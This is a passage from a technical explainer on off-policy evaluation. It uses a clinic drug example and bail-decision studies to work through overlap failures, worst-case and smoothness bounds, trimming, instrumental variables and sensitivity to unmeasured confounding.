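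In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise with 663 advertising trials and more than 5,000 recorded features per user. For outcomes near the final purchase, the median true increase was 5%. A cross-fitted relative of the doubly robust estimator gave a median of 24%, and matching people with similar estimated propensities gave 64%. For early outcomes, the true median was 29%, and the two methods gave 83% and 173%. Overestimates would be expected if the platform uses signals missing from the recorded features to show advertisements to people who were already likely to respond.

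### Simulated sequences

Long sequences of decisions are expensive to test on real people, so researchers use simulators, where they can run any policy and measure its true value. Voloshin and colleagues compared many methods this way in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, on tasks from small grids to Atari games played from the screen image. No method was best on every task. Importance weighting was competitive when sequences were short and the new policy was similar to the one that produced the logs. When sequences were longer or the policies differed more, methods that fit a model of future outcomes, such as fitted Q evaluation, tended to do better.

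In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu and colleagues scored each method on many target policies of different quality in simulated control tasks. They measured the error in the estimated values, whether the method ranked the policies correctly, and how well its top-ranked policy performed. Saito and colleagues point out that ranking is hard to test with real data because a company would have to deploy many policies. Evaluation is easier in a simulator than in a hospital in one respect, because the analyst usually sees everything that determines what happens next.

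### Ranking policies and measuring their value

A method can estimate each policy's value poorly and still rank the policies well. Suppose the clinic is considering giving drug B in 20% of visits instead of 10%. The new policy's value is 0.54, against 0.52 for the old one. A live test with 1,000 visits under each policy estimates the difference with a standard error of 0.022, so it would rank the worse policy higher about 18% of the time. Plain weighting on 1,000 old records has a standard error of 0.009 for the difference and would make that mistake about 1% of the time.

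The old log estimates the new policy's value less precisely than 1,000 live visits do, with a standard error of 0.019 against 0.016. But it estimates the difference between the two policies more precisely, because it uses the same patients to estimate both values. If the log happens to contain many patients who recovered, both estimates rise together and the difference hardly changes. In a live test, each policy has a different group of patients, so chance differences between the groups add to the error. The log's advantage disappears when the policies differ greatly. If the new policy gives B in 90% of visits, the standard error of the difference is 0.069 from the log and still 0.022 from the live test.

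Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found the same effect in 10,000 simulated comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms. Comparing the average outcomes of two live groups picked the worse algorithm in 27.49% of trials. Plain weighting on data from only one of the algorithms picked the worse one in 9.05%, although its estimates of each algorithm's value were noisier. The offline comparison relied on exact propensities, which an ordinary live test doesn't need.

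Offline ranking is also better at separating good groups of policies from bad ones than at identifying the best policy. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, used records of randomised trials to decide whether policies that keep learning would be worth deploying. On synthetic data where a treatment helped some people and harmed others, the learning policies clearly beat a fixed split, but several of them scored about the same. The researchers therefore use the scores for screening and don't expect them to predict the exact order, partly because the offline score describes a fixed rule while the deployed policy keeps changing.

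### Making live tests more precise

In *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) state that off-policy evaluation cannot generally replace live tests, because it becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from the one that produced the logged data. They instead use importance weights to analyse the live test itself.

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, explains why this helps. When both policies would have taken the same action, the outcome adds noise to the comparison and no information about the difference. An ordinary live test still gives that outcome full weight. Jeunen pools the records of both groups and treats them as one log. If a share $p$ of the traffic went to policy $\pi$ and the rest to $\pi'$, each record gets the weight

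$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)-\pi'(a \mid x)}{p\,\pi(a \mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi'(a \mid x)}.$$

The weight is zero where the policies agree. The analyst also subtracts a constant, chosen to minimise the noise, from every outcome and averages the weighted results.

In the clinic's test of 20% against 10%, with 1,000 visits under each policy, patients on B get a weight of 0.67 and patients on A a weight of −0.12. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.022 to 0.003, and an ordinary comparison would need about 59 times as many patients to match it. The clinic example favors this method, since its propensities are exact and most patients would get drug A under either policy. Jeunen proves that, with the best constant, the weighted estimate never has a higher variance than the ordinary comparison of group averages. If the policies never take the same action, the two estimates are equally precise.

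The proof requires the probabilities that both policies assigned to each action. Some companies would have to estimate these, and Sakhi and colleagues offer versions that allow for errors in the estimates. Konishi and colleagues instead construct a policy halfway between the two being compared, then estimate the difference from the first policy to the middle one and from the middle one to the second. In experiments built from real logs of video recommendations, this method picked the worse algorithm no more often than existing methods that used twice as much test data.

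## What can be said about actions the old policy never took?

Suppose the clinic considers a policy that gives drug A in 10% of visits, drug B in 60% and drug C in 30%. In the log, A succeeded in about 50% of patients and B in about 70%, but no patient received C.

More of the same records would not help, because the log would look the same whether C cured every patient or none. The new policy would be worth 0.77 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. A method that uses only the log must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

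Standard software returns a number anyway. The expected estimates for the clinic are:

| Method | Estimate | Success rate it implies for C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.47 | 0% |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.67 | 67% |
| Model that predicts the log's average for an unfamiliar drug | 0.63 | 52% |
| Model that treats A, B and C as doses 1, 2 and 3 and fits a straight line | 0.74 | 90% |

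Nothing in the output tells the user which success rate the software assumed. A doubly robust estimate simply repeats its model's guess for C.

The average weight is a warning sign here, because its expected value is 0.7 instead of 1. In a log of 1,000 visits, chance would move it by only about 0.06. An analyst who uses only an outcome model computes no weights, and so misses this sign.

Such gaps are common. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) cites clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients, and advertising systems that show an advertisement only when set criteria are met. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) notes that full overlap may be infeasible when there are many actions and many of them perform badly. Rankings are an extreme case. Three products can appear in six orders, and a site that always uses one order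 has no records of the other five.

### Bounds that assume only a range of outcomes

Instead of guessing C's success rate, the analyst can report every value the new policy might have. The policy's value splits into a part that the log can estimate and a part that it can't:

$$V(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)>0}\pi(a \mid x)\,r^*(x,a)\Big]}_{V_{\text{tried}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)=0}\pi(a \mid x)\,r^*(x,a)\Big]}_{V_{\text{untried}}}.$$

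Suppose every outcome lies between $\ell$ and $u$, and let $m$ be the share of the new policy's decisions that go to untried actions. The untried part is then at least $\ell m$ and at most $u m$, so

$$V_{\text{tried}} + \ell m \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; V_{\text{tried}} + u m.$$

In the clinic, the tried part is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.47, and $m$ is 0.3. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the new policy's value is between 0.47 and 0.47 + 0.3 = 0.77. Reporting such a range is called *partial identification*. The old policy's value of 0.52 is inside the range, so we can't tell from the log whether the new policy would be better.

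The range has a width of $(u-\ell)\,m$, which doesn't depend on the length of the log. A longer log only makes the estimates of the two ends more precise. With 1,000 visits, each end has a standard error of about 0.03, because only about 100 patients received B.

The method goes back to Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a 1989 working paper that became a journal article in 1990. The blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains the main step. The average outcome if everyone were treated combines the recorded outcomes of people who received the treatment with the outcomes that untreated people would have had with it. Nobody can observe the second set of outcomes, so the analyst replaces their average with its lowest and highest possible values.

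Manski's bounds need no assumption about why some people received the treatment, but they are wide. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the range for the average effect of a treatment always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, so it can never show whether the treatment helps. The clinic's range is narrower because it relies on the lottery between A and B. (A later section covers bounds for logs that omit the reasons for past decisions.)

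Worst-case bounds can also be useful for an action that the old policy took very rarely. Suppose the clinic had given C in one visit in 1,000, and C worked half the time. Each patient on C would have a weight of 300, and with 1,000 visits the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 0.85 wide. Treating C as untried and allowing for noise in the results for A and B gives an interval about 0.49 wide. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops this idea for comparisons of two treatments. The method uses an ordinary estimate where propensities are above a threshold and worst-case bounds elsewhere. In the paper's simulations, its intervals were shorter than conventional ones.

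### What one more assumption can do

Now suppose the clinic's pharmacologists believe that C's success rate is within 0.1 of B's, so between 0.6 and 0.8. The new policy's value is then between 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.65 and 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.71. The whole range is above 0.52, so under this assumption we can now conclude that the new policy is better.

The conclusion now depends on the assumption, so a reader who doubts the pharmacologists has no reason to accept the result. Nothing in the log supports a limit of 0.1 over one of 0.6, and a limit of 0.6 would widen the range to between 0.50 and 0.77, making the answer uncertain again.

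The new policy beats 0.52 if C succeeds in more than one patient in six, a much weaker requirement than C being within 0.1 of B. But the clinic could also switch to the policy that gives A in 10% of visits and B in the rest, which is worth 0.68. The new policy beats that only if C is better than B, and the pharmacologists' assumption doesn't settle whether it is.

A small trial could replace the assumption. If C's true success rate is about 70%, giving it to roughly 80 randomly chosen patients would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

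### Assuming that similar people respond similarly

The pharmacologists' assumption connects one drug to another. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, instead connect people who received an action to similar people who did not. Their approach can't help with drug C, which nobody received, but it suits a drug that doctors gave only to some kinds of patients.

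Suppose the clinic gave B only to patients aged 60 or under, with a 70% success rate at 60. If the rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, it is between 60% and 80% at age 70 and between 45% and 95% at age 85. In general, let $L$ be the largest possible change in the expected outcome per unit of distance between two situations. The lowest expected outcome of action $a$ in situation $x$ is then

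$$\max_{j}\big[\hat r(x_j,a) - L\,d(x,x_j)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance and $j$ runs over the logged situations in which the old policy sometimes took $a$. The highest is the smallest value of $\hat r(x_j,a) + L\,d(x,x_j)$. Both ends must also stay within the possible range of outcomes. If the analyst believes that older patients never do better on B than younger ones, the upper limit stays at 70% for everyone over 60.

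The analyst still uses an outcome model, but only where there are data to fit it. Elsewhere, the analyst assumes a limit on how quickly the true outcomes can change, rather than assuming that the model extrapolates correctly.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on one hour of Yahoo's randomised front-page log. From 16,628 records they kept the 10,086 that matched a policy of showing the weaker half of the articles only to readers who scored above 0.5 on one recorded feature. They then estimated what the click rate would be if the cut-off were lowered to between 0.25 and 0.4, so that more readers saw those articles. They checked the estimates against the full random log.

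The outcome model alone overestimated the new policies' click rates. With $L = 1$, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than bounds that assumed only that click rates lie between 0 and 100%. That is a weak baseline, since click rates on the page were only a few percent. With larger values of $L$, the bounds consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random log.

Choosing $L$ is difficult. Khan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision, as with the one-in-six calculation for drug C. For example, a site that wants a click rate of at least 4.5% from the policy with a cut-off of 0.3 can count on it if $L$ is at most 0.5. Someone who knows the readers then has to judge whether an $L$ that small is plausible.

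The log can show that a value of $L$ is too small, because fitted outcomes may change faster than it allows, but not that a value is large enough, because outcomes may change faster where there are no records. In a test on a yeast classification data set with eight features scaled from 0 to 1, samples of 10,000 records usually ruled out $L = 2$ but never $L = 5$. With $L = 5$, however, two cases that differ by 0.2 on a single feature place no limit on each other's outcomes, so the assumption does little to narrow the range.

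The yeast test also shows that the ends of a range need error bars. With 1,000 records, the interval that assumed only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 contained the true value, to within 0.01, in just 75% of samples, even though that assumption was certainly correct. With 10,000 records, it did so in 99%. Established methods can add error bars to these simple bounds, but Khan and colleagues leave doing so for smoothness bounds to future work.

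### Changing a rule that never varied

When the old policy is a fixed rule, overlap fails in every case where a new rule would act differently. If the rule is a cut-off on a finely graded score, people just above and just below it are nearly alike but receive different actions, and *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses this local variation as a substitute for randomness. People far from the cut-off have no similar counterparts who received the other action, so evaluating a much higher or lower cut-off requires extrapolation.

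*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release arrested people before trial on a signature bond, which requires no money upfront, or to demand cash bail. A scoring tool gives each person points for factors such as a current violent charge and earlier convictions. It flags everyone with four or more points, and no one with fewer, as being at elevated risk of new violent criminal activity.

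The researchers had data from a trial of 1,891 cases before a single judge, who saw the tool's output in 948 of them, chosen at random. The tool flagged people with four points or more. Comparing the two groups at each points total gives the effect of showing the judge that output, but not the effect of flagging someone with three points or of not flagging someone with five.

To fill the gap, the researchers assumed that the effect changes gradually from one points total to the next, and they limited the change per point to three times the largest jump in the data. For people without a flag, the effect hardly varied, and the limit was 4.7 percentage points per point. For people with a flag, the effect jumped sharply between five and six points, and the limit was 130 percentage points per point, which rules out nothing. The data therefore gave some information about removing flags and essentially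 none about adding them.

The method then calculates each possible cut-off's value in the worst case that the data and the assumption allow, and picks the cut-off with the highest worst-case value. Estimating the existing rule's value requires no extrapolation. The method adopts a new rule only if its worst-case value is higher than the existing rule's value, so it keeps the existing rule when the evidence is weak.

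The result depends on how bad a new violent offence is compared with an unnecessary flag, which can lead to detention. If the offence is between 1 and 11 times as bad as the flag, the method raises the cut-off from four points to six, which removes 95% of flags. At 11 times or more, it keeps the existing cut-off of four.

In other analyses, the method fell back to the original rule sooner. When the researchers let it change the points for each risk factor instead of the cut-off, it returned to the original points once an offence cost at least five times as much as a flag. When they attached the cost to the judge's bail decision instead of the flag, no change was safe unless they ignored statistical uncertainty altogether. The tool had only small effects on the judge's decisions and on what arrested people did, and the estimates were too noisy to support a new rule.

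The safety guarantee holds only if the effects change as gradually as assumed, and the researchers used a confidence level of only 80%. Caution can also limit the improvement. In an artificial example where treating everyone was best, the old rule treated people with scores of 10 or more, and the method lowered the cut-off only to 4. That raised the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone. Caution can also keep a bad existing rule in place because it is the only one with a known value.

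### Why better records make overlap harder

Analysts usually try to record more about each case to make the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more plausible. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that this makes overlap harder to satisfy, because the more an analyst knows about a patient, the better they can predict what the doctor did.

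Suppose the clinic's doctors choose between A and B by judgement instead of a lottery. Ten signs each multiply or divide the odds of B by 1.5, starting from the usual odds of 1 to 9. For a patient with all ten signs against B, the propensity of B falls from 10% to about 0.2%. If that patient did receive B, a target policy that gives B in 90% of visits would put a weight of about 470 on the visit instead of 9. If the clinic records none of the signs, every propensity appears to be 10% and overlap looks fine, but any sign that also affects recovery is then an unmeasured confounder.

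Most precision guarantees need *strict overlap*, meaning that every propensity lies between some minimum $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. D'Amour and colleagues show that if $\eta$ is 10%, no model can predict the treatment correctly in more than 90% of cases. A model that exceeds 90% accuracy on new cases is therefore evidence that strict overlap fails for that $\eta$.

Strict overlap also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. Suppose half of the people received the treatment, $\eta$ is 10%, and the recorded features are unrelated to one another within each group. With 100 features, the difference between the groups' means, averaged over the features, can be at most 0.27 standard deviations. With 10,000 features, the limit is 0.027, so the groups must have almost the same average on nearly every feature. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong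 requirement for observational studies.

The problem does not arise if the old policy chose at random with known probabilities, because recording more about a reader doesn't change those probabilities. It is milder if only a few features influenced the choice. An analyst can sometimes leave out a feature that predicts the treatment and is connected to the outcome only through it, such as which doctor was on duty, but judging whether a feature meets that condition requires outside knowledge.

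Tamano proposes basing the weights on an earlier situation instead of the current one. Severely ill patients may never receive B, but other patients whose records looked the same last month may have stayed well enough to get it. Overlap can then hold for last month's records even though it fails for today's. The method requires that, given last month's records, the outcome model's error for each drug doesn't depend on the patient's current condition. This can't be checked from the log for severely ill patients on B, because the log contains none.

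### Trimming changes the question

A common response to poor overlap is *trimming*, or dropping the cases where one of the actions was very unlikely and estimating the average for the rest. Suppose a quarter of the clinic's patients have kidney disease and never receive B. After trimming, the analyst can estimate how B does among the other three quarters. That estimate is useful for judging a policy that continues to withhold B from kidney patients. For a policy that gives B to everyone, it leaves out the patients whose results are most uncertain, and they may not respond to B as the others do.

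D'Amour and colleagues show that trimming can also remove most of the data. The share of cases left can't exceed the error rate of the best possible prediction of the treatment, divided by the analyst's minimum propensity. With a minimum of 10%, at most half of the cases remain if the treatment is 95% predictable, and at most a tenth if it is 99% predictable. The remaining patients are those whose doctors were undecided, and they may differ from the patients the new policy is meant for.

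Analysts can instead change the policy and keep the population. Sachdeva and colleagues consider choosing only among policies whose actions appear in the log. For the clinic, that could mean replacing C with B, which gives the policy with an estimated value of 0.68. The log supports that estimate, but the clinic still has no evidence about whether C works.

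## What if the log omits the reasons for past decisions?

Court files often include a judge's decision but not the reasons for it. Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 arrested people whose files look identical. Fifty of them have brought relatives who promise to get them to court, but nobody writes this down. If released, 10% of the people with relatives present would miss their court date, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases 45 of the people with relatives present and 15 of those without.

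On average, 10.5 of the 60 released people miss court, or 17.5%. An analyst using this log to evaluate an algorithm that releases everyone with such a file would predict the same rate. The true rate is 25%, because about 36% of the people the judge detained would have missed court. The relatives are a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that judges' private information is likely to make evaluations misleading, so its warning applies to most tools that predict a defendant's behaviour.

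Bail has a second difficulty. In the clinic example, every patient has an outcome under some drug, but a detained person has no chance to miss court or reoffend, so the log has outcomes only for people who were free. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it also affects hiring and lending (Chen, Li and Mao, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, 2025). In addition, a judge who sets bail doesn't decide who stays in jail, because some people can pay and others can't (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

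One response is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests doing this where experts agree. If judges consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant, the analyst assumes that such defendants would have failed if released. This gives an answer where overlap fails, but if the judges share a prejudice, the filled-in data will treat it as fact. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in these outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

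### Lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people, including in traits the log omits. Some judges release more people than others. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) and Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used a method called contraction, which relies on these differences, to compare algorithms with judges.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 people and a strict judge releases 60. The log records outcomes for all 80 people the lenient judge released, so the analyst has the algorithm choose 20 of them to detain. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining 60 reoffended with how many of the strict judge's 60 did. According to Chen and colleagues, this work showed that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

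In this comparison, the algorithm chooses only among people whom the lenient judge had already approved for release, so it benefits from whatever that judge noticed in the courtroom. The result applies only to a lenient judge's decisions followed by an algorithm's, so it doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom the judge detained.

Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, or instrument, which is something that shifts the decision without otherwise being connected to the outcome. An instrument must meet three conditions:

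- It must change the decision, so the judges must differ in how often they release similar people.
- It must be unrelated to the hidden factors, which random assignment ensures.
- It must affect the outcome only through the decision. This could fail if strict judges also order more drug testing or monitoring, which may change how released people behave.

Suppose the lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 people and 14 of them miss court, while the strict judge releases 60 and 6 of them miss court. If the lenient judge had released all 100, between 14 and 34 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 20 detained people would have done so. The same calculation for the strict judge gives a range of 6 to 46. Both judges see the same mix of people, so the narrower range applies to the strict judge's cases too.

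To get a single number, we must also assume that, given the recorded facts, drawing the lenient judge raises a person's chance of release by an amount unrelated to their risk. The rate of missed court dates among all defendants is then the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases, or (14 − 6)/(80 − 60) = 40%. But 40% lies outside the range of 14% to 34%, so the assumption must be false in this example. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, 40% is the failure rate of the 20 extra people, who are riskier than average because both judges release the safest people first. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and they derive bounds that don't require them.

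*Proxy variables* are another option when the log contains imperfect traces of the hidden factor. If the clinic's doctors chose drugs partly by how robust a patient looked, the usual approach needs two proxies for robustness. The first, such as whether the patient took the stairs, may influence the doctor's choice but must have no effect of its own on recovery. The second, such as a health questionnaire the doctor never saw, may be related to recovery but must not influence the doctor's choice or be affected by the drug. The proxies must also vary enough with robustness to distinguish its levels. An analyst can't confirm from the log that a proxy meets these conditions.

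### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

Many logs have no suitable instrument or proxies. The analyst can then assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the decisions and calculate the range of results within that limit. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses a model credited to Tan, which limits the change in the odds of an action:

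$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a \mid x,u)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a \mid x,u)\big)}{\mu(a \mid x)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a \mid x)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

Here $u$ is the hidden factor, $\mu(a \mid x)$ is the propensity that the analyst can estimate from the log, and $\mu(a \mid x,u)$ is the real probability of action $a$ for someone with that hidden factor. $\Gamma$ is the *sensitivity parameter*. If it equals 1, there is no unmeasured confounding.

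Suppose the clinic's doctors chose between drugs A and B by judgement, and the log shows the same figures as before. B went to 10% of patients, so the odds of getting it were 1:9. With $\Gamma = 2$, a particular patient's odds could have been between 1:18 and 2:9, or a probability between about 5% and 18%.

The same limit restricts how much the patients on the two drugs can differ. By Bayes' rule, any hidden type of patient is at most twice as common among those who received A as among those who received B, and at least half as common. B failed in 30% of the patients who received it. Had the patients on A received B instead, it would therefore have failed in between 15% and 60% of them, so it would have succeeded in between 40% and 85%. The success rate if everyone received B is then between

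$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.40 = 0.43 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.835.$$

The same calculation for A gives 0.475 to 0.525. A's range is much narrower because 90% of patients received A, so the log contains most patients' outcomes under A. The policy that gives B in 90% of visits, which seemed to be worth 0.68, could be worth anything from 0.43 to 0.80, a range that includes the old policy's 0.52.

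B looks better than A for any $\Gamma$ below 5/3. At 5/3, the two drugs could be equally good for every patient and the log would look the same. In that case, the patients on A would have recovered 50% of the time on either drug and the patients on B 70% of the time, because the doctors gave B to people who were more likely to recover anyway. Failures are then 50/30 = 5/3 times as common among patients on A as among patients on B, which is the most the limit allows.

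When the log records many features, an analyst finds the range by changing the weights. Bruns-Smith shows that the model allows each record's weight to be multiplied by a number between $\mu + (1-\mu)/\Gamma$ and $\mu + (1-\mu)\Gamma$, where $\mu$ is the propensity from the log. For B, this multiplier can be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.9. To find the lower end of the range, the analyst shifts as much weight as possible from successes to failures while keeping the average multiplier at 1. Without that condition, the analyst would multiply every success's weight by 0.55 and get 0.385, which is lower than any hidden factor within the limit could produce.

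### Which value of Γ is reasonable?

The log doesn't show how strong the confounding from unrecorded reasons is. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend consulting experts such as the doctors who made the decisions. They also suggest reporting the confounding strength $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion fails, so that readers can judge whether confounding that strong is plausible.

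For the clinic, that value means that if the drugs were equally good, the doctors would have given B to about 13.5% of the patients who were going to recover and about 6% of those who were not. A doctor may be able to judge whether anyone could pick patients that well by eye. These percentages describe the worst case, in which the hidden factor predicts recovery perfectly. A factor that predicts recovery only roughly would have to influence the choice of drug by more than 5/3 to explain the whole difference.

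The recorded factors can suggest how strong a hidden one might be. Suppose the strongest recorded sign multiplies or divides the odds of B by 1.5. One hidden sign of the same strength would leave B ahead, but two acting together could shift the odds by a factor of 2.25, enough to explain B's advantage. But a doctor's overall impression may matter more than anything in the record. The Facebook trials described earlier also showed that estimates can remain badly wrong after adjusting for thousands of recorded features.

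Sampling error lowers the threshold further. In a log of 1,000 visits, the 95% confidence interval for B's success rate runs from about 61% to 79%. At 61%, the drugs could be equally good with a $\Gamma$ of 50/39, or about 1.3.

Values of $\Gamma$ from different papers may not be comparable. The definition above compares a patient's odds with the average odds in the same recorded situation. Namkoong and colleagues follow an older model by Rosenbaum, which compares the odds of two patients who differ only in the hidden factor. On that scale, the same amount of confounding gives the clinic a threshold of 7/3 instead of 5/3.

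### Hidden factors in a sequence of decisions

Hidden factors bias an estimate more when they influence many decisions about the same person. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, half the patients recover and half don't, whichever treatments they get. At each step, doctors choose between two treatments, and they choose the first for 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of those who won't, which is a $\Gamma$ of 2 on Rosenbaum's scale.

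The first treatment's true cure rate is 50%, however many decisions are made. After one decision, an evaluation would estimate it at 59%. After five, the patients who received the treatment every time would be mostly those who were going to recover, so the estimate for always giving it would be 85%. After ten, it would be 97%. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is almost always unreliable if hidden factors can affect every decision.

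They therefore focus on cases where only one decision is confounded. In a simulation of sepsis treatment lasting up to five steps, they compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The simulated doctors' first choice depended on a hidden factor that also improved the patient's course. The strength of this dependence was a $\Gamma$ of 5, so the doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of one group and 31% of the other. The doctors' later choices depended only on recorded facts. The researchers' bounds showed antibiotics to be better for every assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which divides each good outcome by $\Gamma$ and multiplies each bad one by it, stopped supporting this conclusion at 1.75.

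In a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation favoured a policy that adapted to each child's progress, even though that policy was actually worse. With $\Gamma$ set at 2, the method's bounds showed that hidden factors alone could explain the apparent advantage.

These results depend on knowing which decision was confounded. A hospital could plausibly have little information about a patient on arrival and follow a protocol afterwards, but this poorly describes the records behind the AI Clinician, where doctors monitored patients and adjusted doses throughout. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing for even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method, because the calculation becomes much harder.

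Bounds for long sequences can be narrower if the hidden factor is new at each step. Bruns-Smith gives the example of a central bank reacting to oil-price shocks, where an earthquake in an oil field this quarter doesn't help predict next quarter's shock. In such cases the analyst can work backwards as in fitted Q evaluation, choosing the worst allowed weights at each step, and the uncertainty no longer multiplies. If the clinic's hidden factor changed at random between visits, the range for five visits with $\Gamma = 2$ would be five times the range for one, or 2.2 to 4.0 successes. If the factor stayed with the patient, each of the five weights could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.9 in the same direction, and their product by a factor of up to 25.

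Experts can sometimes narrow the range further. A hidden factor causes bias only if it affects both the choice of action and what happens next, and $\Gamma$ limits only its effect on the choice. Bruns-Smith shows how to also limit its effect on what happens next, for example by bounding how much faster a patient's condition could deteriorate because of something unrecorded.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same odds limit to sequences with no end. They define a range that contains exactly the values the data and the assumptions allow. They assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factor, and warn that without this assumption an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative".

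Kallus and Zhou say that their condition covers fixed traits such as poverty, while Bruns-Smith argues that persistent traits are the hard case and nearly universal in medicine. Bruns-Smith's argument is more convincing for patients. If poverty affects both treatment and recovery, a patient's past treatments are evidence of their poverty, so the current recorded state leaves out information that matters for the future. Bruns-Smith also considers the bounds of Namkoong and colleagues too wide for practical use, even with a single confounded decision.

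### Comparing a judge with an algorithm that never decided alone

An experiment can avoid the need for $\Gamma$ without randomising the decision itself. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) returns to the Dane County trial, in which a random draw determined whether the judge saw the risk tool's output. The trial had no group in which the tool set bail by itself, because no court would allow that, but the researchers still worked out bounds on how well it would have done.

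They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses court or reoffends, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have done neither. In 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation. The judge and the tool agreed in 659 of these, so their errors there are identical, whatever they are. Only the disagreements matter:

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Cases | Would the person have failed if released? |
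|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | In the log |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Unknown |

Suppose 5% of the 195 committed a new violent offence, about the rate in the whole trial. The tool would then have been wrong about roughly 185 of them and the judge about 10, a difference of 175 errors. In the other 89 cases, the tool could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge to 89 more. In total, the tool would have made between 86 and 264 more errors than the judge. Its error rate would be between 9 and 28 percentage points higher, whatever the judge's unrecorded reasons were.

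The researchers' own bounds also use the other half of the trial, which can narrow the range. They found that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors about missed court dates and new violent offences than the judge, mainly by demanding cash bail unnecessarily. They report that a large language model also did worse than the judge.

The researchers can calculate the exact effect of showing the tool's recommendations to the judge. Random assignment means that both halves of the trial contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge correctly releases more of them in one half, that half must have equally fewer unnecessary bail orders. This gives the difference in unnecessary bail orders without requiring the number in either half. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

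These findings come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration. They also depend on counting both kinds of error equally. If a violent offence counted as about ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail order, the figures above would no longer be enough to prove that the judge did better. And the method scores a decision only by what the person would do if released, so it ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the offence.

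Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to fairness. A regulator may ask whether some other algorithm would be more accurate for two groups of people without treating them more unequally. If fairness means giving both groups the same decision at similar rates, measuring it requires no outcomes, so the missing ones affect only accuracy. In some cases, the data can show that the existing algorithm is not among the best available trade-offs, whatever the missing outcomes were. The researchers then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, again whatever those outcomes were. They have not yet applied the method to real data. Calculating the whole set of best trade-offs exactly still requires strict overlap and the assumption that the recorded facts explain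 why outcomes are missing.

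## Can causal knowledge stand in for missing data?

The log contains no patient on drug C, but the clinic's pharmacologists may know how C acts in the body, and another hospital may have tried it. To use such evidence, an analyst has to assume that some causes work the same way for a different drug or in a different place. Analysts often draw these assumptions as a *causal diagram*, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A missing arrow means the analyst assumes that one thing doesn't directly affect another.

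### Moving a result to another population

Suppose the clinic finds that drug B succeeds in 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones. Three-quarters of its patients are mild cases, which gives the overall rate of 70%. A second clinic is considering B, but only a quarter of its patients are mild cases.

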